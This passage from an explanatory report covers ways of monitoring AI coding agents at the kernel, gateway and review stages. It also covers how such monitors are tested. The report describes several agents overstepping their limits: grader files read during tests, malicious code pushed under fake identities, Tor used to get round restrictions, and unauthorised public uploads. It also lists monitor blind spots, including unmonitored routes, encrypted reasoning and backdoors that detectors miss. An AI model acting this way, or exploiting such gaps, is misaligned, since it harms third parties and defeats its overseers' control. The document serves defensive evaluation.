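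Each clue fails in some situations. Ancestry identifies the agent but not which of its 50 responses caused the action. Timing doesn't help with the later stages of a long build, and argument matching finds nothing when the branch names appear only in a script and not in the model's response. Zheng and colleagues say that the three together establish causes definitively, which seems too strong for a method based on time windows and similar text.

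The AgentSight paper describes three test cases. In the most relevant, an agent had to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the wrong arguments, and the second model identified the repeated error. The third case involved six coding agents that sometimes delayed one another by locking the same files.

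These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm. AgentSight also only observes and doesn't intervene. In the first case, the data had already left by the time the second model judged the trace.

### What the recording costs

AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9%, depending on the task. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured the slowdown again in *AgentLoupe*, using similar tasks, a newer version of Claude Code and a different machine. The first three columns of figures are averages of three runs from the original test, and the last column is an average of five runs from the later one.

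| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time | Added time in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

With so few runs, differences of this size could come from the large variation in the model's response times. The largest increase in one test wasn't the largest in the other. Both tests still suggest that recording adds far less delay than a typical review by a second model.

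### Work that starts after the agent has finished

AgentSight follows the agent's descendant processes, so it misses work that other processes start. Suppose the agent schedules `cleanup.sh` to run every night. The operating system's scheduler starts the script hours later, so the script is outside the agent's process tree and the model's response is far outside the half-second window. AgentSight would record the agent creating the schedule, but not the script's deletions.

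AgentLoupe deals with this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs it. In the example, the label would pass from the agent to the script, and then to the Git process that deletes the branches at night. An investigator could then find the conversation that led to the deletion.

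Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on a harmful scheduled job and on a case where one session left an instruction in a file that a later session followed. AgentLoupe linked the effect to its origin in both cases and increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%.

Labels can spread too far, however. If the agent edits a widely used settings file, every program that reads the file could inherit the label, and the log would wrongly link unrelated activity to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each new prompt a fresh label and recording only a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread wrongly or get lost. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a similar system that leaves out the prompts, lists pipes and shared memory among the channels it doesn't yet follow. A kernel-level record is therefore complete only for the kinds of event its designers chose to record.

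### What agents do in runs that pass

AgentSpy audits an agent before a company relies on it. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of every process. It reduces each run to three lists: the commands that ran, the files they read or wrote, and the hosts they contacted. Fixed rules produce these lists, so the same log always gives the same result.

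Bühler and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent program on 77 tasks with three models, repeating each combination of task and model three times. In 88 combinations, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on those 88 and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, or 18%.

This figure varied by model, from 2 of 40 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 3 of 21 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 11 of 27 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In six cases, all with DeepSeek, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In eight, it had contacted a service the task didn't call for, and in five it had explored the machine outside its workspace.

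The 18% is the share of combinations in which at least one of three runs contained such activity, so the rate per run is probably lower. Some of the activity was fairly innocent. In one flagged run, the agent checking a bibliography tried ordinary web searches after its other lookups had failed. The figure measures what a test of the final result misses, not what a tool-call log misses. Those web searches, for example, appear in the agent's trajectory as plain commands.

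A separate security test is closer to the problem of hidden effects. Bühler and colleagues took one attack from each of five categories, in which a skill tells the agent to run a harmful script. They ran each task five times with the instruction and five times without it, 50 runs in all. AgentSpy checked the system calls against rules for four kinds of behaviour:

- reading passwords or private keys
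- changing files outside the workspace
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list

The agent carried out the harmful instruction in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them. It caught every instance of data theft, destruction, denial of service and malware. The four runs it missed were all backdoors, in which the script changed the project's Git settings so that a later upload could go to the wrong server. The change stayed inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to write, and no upload took place during the run.

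AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where one was possible. In the other 18 of the 50 runs, the agent did something harmful. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and the runs covered only five tasks. An agent that needs to contact many new hosts would probably trigger more false alarms unless somebody kept its list of approved hosts up to date.

### Blocking a system call before it takes effect

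Recording system calls helps an investigator, but it leaves the same problem as any other log: the harm has already happened. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a system that holds each relevant system call until it has decided whether to allow it:

1. When a tool tries to use a file, start a program, reach the network or control another process, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to AgentBouncer.
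2. AgentBouncer checks whether it has already decided on the same request in this run. If not, it consults a fixed list of 60 permissions for routine needs, such as running standard system programs.
3. It then checks for a broader permission granted earlier in the run, for example to write anywhere in one temporary folder.
4. If none of these settles the matter, a language model decides. It receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation of the call, and the operation itself. It doesn't receive tool outputs.
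5. If AgentBouncer refuses, the operation fails with an ordinary permission error. The tool often carries on without it, and the agent later receives a note about what AgentBouncer blocked.

The model in step 4 assesses whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse anything unsafe. If an operation doesn't seem necessary, the model has to be more certain that it is safe.

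Most of the engineering goes into avoiding step 4. An average task produced 28,167 decisions, and the language model made fewer than eight of them. Sending every decision to the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13 per task.

In one test, the attacker supplied a tool called `validate_patch`, which checked the agent's code changes as advertised but also tried to delete a system file that stores passwords for user groups. Neither the tool call nor its result showed the attempted deletion. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, so the agent still finished its task.

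Joos and Pradel tried 340 attacks of this kind, combining 85 harmful goals with four ways to reach the agent: an instruction in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned code repository. They compared AgentBouncer with several other defences, including these three:

- Drift compares each tool call with a plan for the task.
- LlamaGuard-Tool classifies each tool call as safe or unsafe.
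- AgentSentinel watches events in the operating system and ends the process after it detects a harmful one.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls that failed | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | 71.5% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 1.0% | 67.1% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 0.25% | 72.9% |

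Drift stopped none of the attacks that came through a malicious tool, a planted script or a poisoned repository, because the calls looked normal. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped most attacks, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. In 24 cases, AgentSentinel ended the process only after the whole harmful effect had occurred. It didn't receive the full address or the content of web requests, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. Some harmful effects, such as ending an unrelated process, produced no event for it to check.

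Blocking entire tool calls rather than individual operations would make far more calls fail than the 0.25% that failed under AgentBouncer. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but the tool usually still worked. For instance, listing files often involves looking up user names, and when AgentBouncer denied that lookup, the command displayed numbers instead.

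AgentBouncer increased the average task time from about 60 seconds to 108 and the cost of model use by 38%. The delay is acceptable for an agent that works in the background but annoying for a developer who is waiting. Removing AgentBouncer's language model would save this time. In the test, the version without it stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks.

Most of the 36 successful attacks used an operation that wasn't clearly harmful on its own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In others, AgentBouncer could detect which file a program tried to change but not what it would write. The attacks came from a fixed set, so they don't measure how well AgentBouncer would perform against someone who designed attacks to mislead its language model.

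*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports more uneven results for a related system called Argus. Argus ends only the process responsible for a forbidden operation and tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way. It stopped between 61% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model behind the agent, and averaged 74%. A team should therefore test such a system with its own model before relying on a published rate.

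### Deciding later

Some operations can't be judged when they happen. *Kairos* gives the example of an agent that follows an online guide and installs a Git hook, a script that Git runs before each saved change. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. But if this one turns out to steal a key, it is too late to refuse the installation.

Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and lets it continue on a temporary copy of the files. In the example, the agent installs the hook in the copy and later saves a change, which runs the hook. The hook tries to send a private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request, and a language model or a person then uses this evidence to discard the hook, so it never reaches the user's real files.

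On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. A stricter version that refused every uncertain operation was no safer, and the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks with it. Kairos can wait only when it can hold back an operation's effects. If the agent needs the answer to an outside request before it can continue, Kairos has to decide immediately whether to allow the request.

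### Permitted actions outside the task

Observing an agent's actions more closely doesn't reveal what the user wanted. A complete list of system calls would show that the agent deleted the branches, but not whether Maria had wanted the remote ones deleted.

The most serious public example of permitted access leading to unauthorised actions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the live internet, some targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

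In the most serious incident, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent seems to have mistakenly treated the project as connected to its task. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

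AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents used that access, and none broke out of its isolated environment. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this a failure of authority, as opposed to a failure of containment, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

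At the level of system calls, downloading a tool from GitHub and submitting malicious code to GitHub both begin with a connection to the same website. To tell them apart, a monitor would have had to read what the agent was sending and compare it with the task. AISI had no monitor built to do this while the test was running. Its security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Similar misconduct over an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm.

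AISI is cautious about drawing conclusions from the incident about ordinary use. Nobody had told the agents not to contact outsiders. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge in the intended way, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. It isn't clear whether the agent understood that the people were real.

AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and finer controls on internet access, which it already used in other evaluations. The internet controls may matter more. If an agent needs the internet only to download tools, a rule can permit downloads from a few sites and block posting. Such a rule would have prevented most of the harmful attempts without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions.

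Bühler and colleagues recount a smaller case of the same pattern, which OpenAI disclosed. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public website without permission because its browser tool required a web address to cite. The upload was technically ordinary, and the agent was trying to meet a requirement of its task.

### Tools on other companies' servers

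System-level monitoring covers only the machine where it runs. When a model provider runs a web search or code on its own servers, the only resulting system calls on the customer's machine are those for its connection to the provider. AgentSight could copy the provider's response, which may list the search and its results, but the customer has no independent record to check it against.

System-level monitors usually treat the provider as trusted. Kairos treats the connection to the provider as part of the agent and assumes that the provider isn't working with an attacker. AgentBouncer trusts the provider with any data sent to it. These assumptions are reasonable when all of an agent's tools run locally, but when the provider runs some of the tools, they leave some of the agent's actions unchecked.

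Tools that other companies offer through MCP raise the same difficulty. Kashyap and colleagues note that some tools are remote services rather than processes on the agent's machine. If the agent asks a remote service to delete a customer's record, the system calls on the agent's machine show some encrypted traffic but no deletion. The same is true of the branch deletion, which happens on the repository server. In both cases the tool call is more informative than the system calls, because it includes the action's name and arguments.

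A company that needs to control such actions has two realistic options. It can turn off the provider's version of a tool and supply its own, which its gateway can then check. Or, if the remote service offers an activity log, the company can compare that log with the agent's tool calls, which can reveal an unexpected action but can't prevent it.

### Reasoning that the customer can't read

AgentSight copies text before the connection encrypts it or after it is decrypted. Bühler and colleagues report that some providers separately encrypt the model's reasoning, so the readable text never exists on the customer's machine and no probe there can copy it. Other providers return only a summary of the reasoning. In the AISI incident, the institute had special access to the models it was testing, but the extract that Willison reproduces still labels the reasoning as summarised.

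The loss matters most when actions are ambiguous. In the summarised extract, the agent planned to delay a message from one of its fake accounts so it would look like independent feedback. The message alone would have looked like an ordinary comment on a code change. The summary kept the plan, but a shorter one could have left it out.

Providers can monitor reasoning that their customers can't read, so customers have to rely more on the agent's actions. Customers can also ask the agent to explain each call in visible text, and AgentBouncer gives such an explanation to its language model. These explanations help in understanding an honest agent, but they are poor evidence about a manipulated one, because whoever influenced its actions may also have influenced its explanations.

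### Agents outside the monitored route

Even the best monitor misses an agent whose traffic doesn't pass through it. An employee might write a small agent that uses a personal API key, or run one on a machine without the company's probes. The monitor records nothing from such an agent, so the dashboard looks the same as it would if the agent behaved perfectly.

Even AI developers monitor some of their own agents much more closely than others. ai.rud.is (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the monitoring of the company's internal traffic. One monitor reads all the responses that contain extended reasoning from common agent programs. Another reads the prompt together with the response, which gives it more context but makes it more expensive to run. Its coverage depends on the type of traffic:

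| Internal traffic | Share that the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic that appears to use tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Suppose an employee builds an unusual agent that falls into the middle row and makes 50 requests to the model. A monitor that picked requests at random would have about a 10% chance of reading any of them. Some agents may not have been monitored at all, since thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the document's topics an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

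All the traffic on one route to a model can go unchecked for months. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where people rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. These filters screened conversations, but monitors of agents' tool calls have the same weakness. A filter that receives no traffic raises no alarms, so an operator can't tell from the lack of alarms that it is disconnected.

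To find such routes, a company needs a record that doesn't depend on the monitor. The model provider's bill is one, because it covers every request made with the company's keys. If the provider charged for 40 million tokens last week and the gateway logged 31 million, the company should look for agents that bypass the gateway. Requests made with personal keys won't appear on that bill, but the firewall may have recorded connections to the provider from machines that aren't supposed to run agents. For tool calls, the company can compare the monitor's log with the repository server's list of deleted branches, mentioned in the section on logging.

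## Measuring how well a monitor works

Comparing the provider's bill with the gateway's log can expose agents that bypass the monitor, but it doesn't show how often the monitor is wrong about the calls it receives. To measure that, a team has to test the monitor on calls for which the right answer is already known.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, use four questions from METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models. Which agents does the monitor cover? Can an agent break it? Can an agent hide an attack from it? And can an attack get past people even after the monitor has flagged it? Most published miss rates (another name for false negative rates) concern only hiding. A fuller test has six steps:

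1. Send a test call along every route.
2. Replay ordinary traffic to count false positives.
3. Replay real incidents to count misses.
4. Add constructed cases for dangers that haven't occurred yet.
5. Hold some cases back until the monitor is finished.
6. Rehearse the response, from the alert to the halted process.

The team should decide beforehand what counts as a catch. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent executes or publishes it. For the branch deletion, a strict rule would count a catch only if the monitor refused the call before Git ran. Looser rules produce better scores. In one test of the Codex reviewer, OpenAI counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if that action wasn't the harmful one. The catch rate was 96.1%.

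### Test calls on every route

The team sends a harmless call through each route on its list, with a unique string in the arguments. The call must be one that the policy refuses, such as a request to delete a nonexistent branch called `route-test-0412`. If the string never appears in the monitor's log, the route bypasses the monitor. If the string appears but the command still ran, the monitor is recording the call without blocking it. Sending the same call through every interception point, as Shaw did, also exposes differences between them. The team should then switch the monitor off and repeat the calls to confirm that they fail.

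This shows that the monitor works on those routes on that day, but it doesn't reveal routes that nobody listed. The team also has to know which calls the monitor is supposed to judge. For example, OpenAI notes that a test call that stays inside Codex's sandbox never reaches Codex's reviewer.

High coverage can still leave out many runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents misses less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups. If there were ten million runs, 0.1% would be 10,000. Those runs wouldn't be a random sample, because they would come mainly from the set-ups least like the ones the company normally tests.

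### Real traffic and real incidents

To measure false positives, the team draws a random sample of sessions and gives the monitor each call with the information it would have had at the time. People then judge only the calls it flags. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, they would read about 40 calls from a sample of 10,000. They can treat the rest as harmless with little error, because at the earlier rate of 10 dangerous calls in 100,000, the sample would contain about one. That also makes the sample almost useless for measuring how often the monitor misses dangerous calls.

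The replay should run at normal speed. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test that sent about 250 samples a second to a monitor set to raise an alarm above 60 requests a minute, so the test itself caused many false alarms. The results should also list each tool separately, since an average across tools can hide a problem like AEGIS's, where every false alarm came from SQL queries.

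Real incidents are the best cases available for measuring what a monitor misses. The monitor should receive each one as it stood just before the harmful call, without the user's later complaint. The main weakness is that these incidents exclude harm nobody noticed, as do Anthropic's 52 overeager actions.

Replaying real incidents through a monitor can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Griffin and colleagues recount an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection of Python software, during a misconfigured security test. The agent's reasoning repeatedly misdescribed its situation. Anthropic's replay of the incident revealed a weakness that no published test had caught. The company's monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when given that reasoning, and about 50% without it.

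### Constructed cases

Real incidents are too few to be the only test of a monitor, and they cover only misbehavior that has already happened. Constructed cases are also needed, but their results depend heavily on who constructs them and how hard they try. Griffin and colleagues tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production. Its measured miss rate on the same tasks ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending only on how they produced the attacks. Their own efforts had little success for several weeks, and a team that stopped during that time would have reported that the monitor missed almost nothing.

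Constructed cases can also contain traces of how they were made. Some of the attacks in this study took the phrase "side task" from the researchers' instructions, though a real agent would be unlikely to write it. The monitor often quoted this phrase when raising an alarm. Other traces made the monitor more lenient, so the resulting errors can go in either direction.

A monitor's miss rate on constructed attacks can be used to estimate its miss rate in use only if someone can explain why those attacks resemble real ones. Griffin and colleagues regard explaining this resemblance as an unsolved problem. Constructed cases are still useful for finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of a monitor.

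Paired test cases are especially useful for overeager actions. In one pair, the agent issues the same command to delete the branches `old-login` and `old-search`, once after the user says "clean up old branches" and once after the user says "delete old-login and old-search from the remote". The monitor should block the first and allow the second. If it blocks both, it is reacting to the command regardless of the request, and a test made up only of dangerous cases would score that as a success.

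### Cases the developers haven't seen

Once developers have fixed a monitor until it passes a test, they can no longer use that test to measure how well it works. Someone who doesn't work on the monitor should therefore hold back some test cases. All versions of the same incident should go in one set, either the open set that developers can see or the held-back set. Ten rewordings of the branch deletion, for example, are nearly the same case, so splitting them would show developers what is in the held-back set. Once developers have changed the monitor in response to a held-back case, that case should move to the open set and be replaced.

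Good results on unseen cases show that a fix works beyond the examples that prompted it, but they can't show how the monitor handles a kind of danger that is missing from both the examples and the unseen cases.

### From alert to halted process

A monitor that reads runs afterwards prevents further harm only if somebody acts on its alerts. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, divide the response into three delays: from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up host names, to reach an outside chatbot. The delays were:

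- 15 minutes at most before the monitor flagged the behaviour
- 3 minutes before a person began to review it
- 2.5 hours before someone killed the run

An agent that makes a call every five seconds would make about 1,800 calls in those last two and a half hours. A faster monitor would have shortened the delay only slightly, since nearly 90% of it came after a person had started looking.

The team can rehearse this by running a harmless agent in an isolated environment and having it make a forbidden call at a time the reviewers don't know. The team then records when the alert arrives, when someone opens it, when the agent's last process ends and when its access tokens stop working. The rehearsal should include a job on another machine, because that job may keep running after the agent stops. At least one rehearsal should take place at night.

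The human reviewers need testing too. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout agents' work and measuring the share that neither the monitor nor a person catches. US airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. People are probably more alert when they suspect a test, so the result is likely to understate the share of flaws missed in normal work.

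Another useful test is to send reviewers many alerts at once. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged runs a week. At that pace, 5,000 alerts from one incident would take them almost two years. They would surely work faster in an emergency, but the only way to find out how much faster is to rehearse one.

### How little small samples prove

Auto mode's published miss rate of 17% comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, and a different set of 52 cases could have given a different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If a team repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

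The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples. For *x* misses in *n* cases, let *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96. The two ends of the interval are then

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With 9 misses in 52 cases, the reviewer's true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9.4% to 29.7%.

A sample with no misses needs only an upper limit. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of

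*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its test, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 6.1%. A monitor that missed 6% of such attacks would still catch all 48 about one time in twenty. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 attacks without a miss.

Repeating a test case provides less evidence than adding a new one. When the company Trajectory Labs tested auto mode, it tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If one attempt in a scenario fails, the other nine probably will too, so the attempts shouldn't be treated as independent. Counting each scenario once gives an upper limit of 4.1% on the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Treating all 720 attempts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the share of attempts that would succeed.

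The truth about a single attempt lies somewhere between these extremes. If *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ the correlation between them, *n* attempts carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 720 attempts are worth about 195, and the limit is 1.5%. That correlation is an assumption, and a test without a single success offers no way to estimate it.

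| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval or upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 9 of 52 real overeager actions missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Auto mode: 57 of 1,000 synthetic leaks missed | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Auto mode: 40 of 10,000 harmless calls blocked | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| AEGIS: 0 of 48 attacks missed | 0% | up to 6% |
| Trajectory Labs: 0 of 720, if attempts are independent | 0% | up to 0.4% |
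| Trajectory Labs: 0 of 72, counting scenarios | 0% | up to 4% |

The real uncertainty is larger than all these intervals suggest, because they cover only random sampling error. The calculation treats the cases as independent and drawn at random from the situations the monitor will face, but they don't quite meet either condition. The 10,000 harmless calls came from one company's employees, and calls from the same session resemble one another. The AEGIS attacks were hand-picked.

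The highest miss rate Griffin and colleagues reported, 23%, came from 100 attacks built on a smaller number of tasks. Treating the attacks as independent would give an interval of 16% to 32%. Their own interval is wider, 11% to 37%, because it allows for the repeated tasks and for randomness in the monitor's answers.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Apollo Research and Anthropic ran a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the reviewer. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

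Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, covers both the unseen attacks and the ones Anthropic had worked from. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, the new rate would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%, and most of the improvement would have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. Apollo also has a commercial interest, since it develops a monitoring product and is looking for more companies to test.

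Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, which used planted instructions that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly every attempt without those checks, so the test can hardly measure what auto mode adds.

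The results are more informative about Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) succeeded with full access, and 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded with Codex's reviewer. The reviewer seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser tools for both products and didn't test the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

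In August 2026, an outside researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode in 60 to 80% of trials. That figure and Apollo's 7% can both be correct, because the two tests used different attacks. Given the higher figure, a buyer shouldn't treat 7% or 0% as an upper limit for a determined attacker.

METR (2026) reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the relevant model.

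### What companies publish about after-the-fact monitoring

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship study from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examined what AI companies report about monitors that read completed runs. It found such reports only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders can't tell from these reports how well either company's monitoring works.

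Pistillo and colleagues criticize Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a person. The difference matters because later filters discard almost all flagged runs. From Anthropic's own figures, the researchers estimate that roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The filters are presumably much better than a random draw, but the published figures don't show how much better.

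OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every run that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

The chance that a person stops an attack is the product of several rates:

coverage × share flagged × share that survives the filters × share that reviewers recognise

Suppose these are 99%, 93%, 80% and 90%, each measured on the attacks that passed the previous stage. The product is 66%, so a third of attacks go unstopped even though the monitor itself misses only 7%. (The figures are invented, but a company that publishes only the 93% leaves readers unable to do this calculation.)

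Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes some of the information GovAI asks for. It gives the share of each kind of traffic that the monitors read and states that human review almost always happens within a week. But Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. As of November, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers at either company.

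### What to ask for and when to retest

A buyer or auditor should ask for counts as well as percentages. The list below combines recommendations from GovAI and from Pistillo and colleagues with the details needed to interpret them.

| Figure | What should come with it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of traffic monitored in each kind of deployment, and a list of known gaps |
| False positive rate | Numbers of blocks and calls, by tool and per session, without calls that skip the monitor |
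| Miss rate on real incidents | Number of incidents and how people found them |
| Miss rate on constructed cases | Number of separate scenarios, attempts per scenario, an interval, and the result with the monitor switched off |
| Miss rate on unseen cases | Who kept the cases, and whether the developers had any access to them |
| End-to-end miss rate | Share of planted flaws that neither the monitor nor a person caught |
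| Response time | Typical and slowest times for alert, review and halt |
| Versions | The reviewer's model, instructions and settings, the agent's model, and the date |

Buyers should also ask who paid for the test and whether the testers were free to publish a bad result. They can't judge a score of 100% unless the seller can say how many scenarios the test contained.

Results go out of date quickly. Auto mode's figures of 17% and 0.4% came from a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5, so most users no longer have the system that was tested. UK AISI tested successive versions of one of Anthropic's internal monitors and found vulnerabilities in every version. Apollo Research plans to repeat its tests when a company ships a new monitor or when the agents' models become riskier. A team should also retest after changing the agent's model, adding a tool or editing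 the policy, and after any incident that the monitor missed.

Comparing two versions of a monitor takes more test cases than teams usually have. If the old version misses 17% of dangerous actions and the new one misses half as many, a team that tests each version on a different random sample needs about 240 dangerous actions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same cases usually requires fewer, because the team can look at the cases where the verdicts changed.

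Operators can send the test calls on each route every day. In production, OpenAI also tracks how often its reviewer approves and rejects actions, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it frequently flags. A sudden fall in rejections may mean that the agents have improved or that the monitor has stopped receiving their calls, and the daily test calls would show which.
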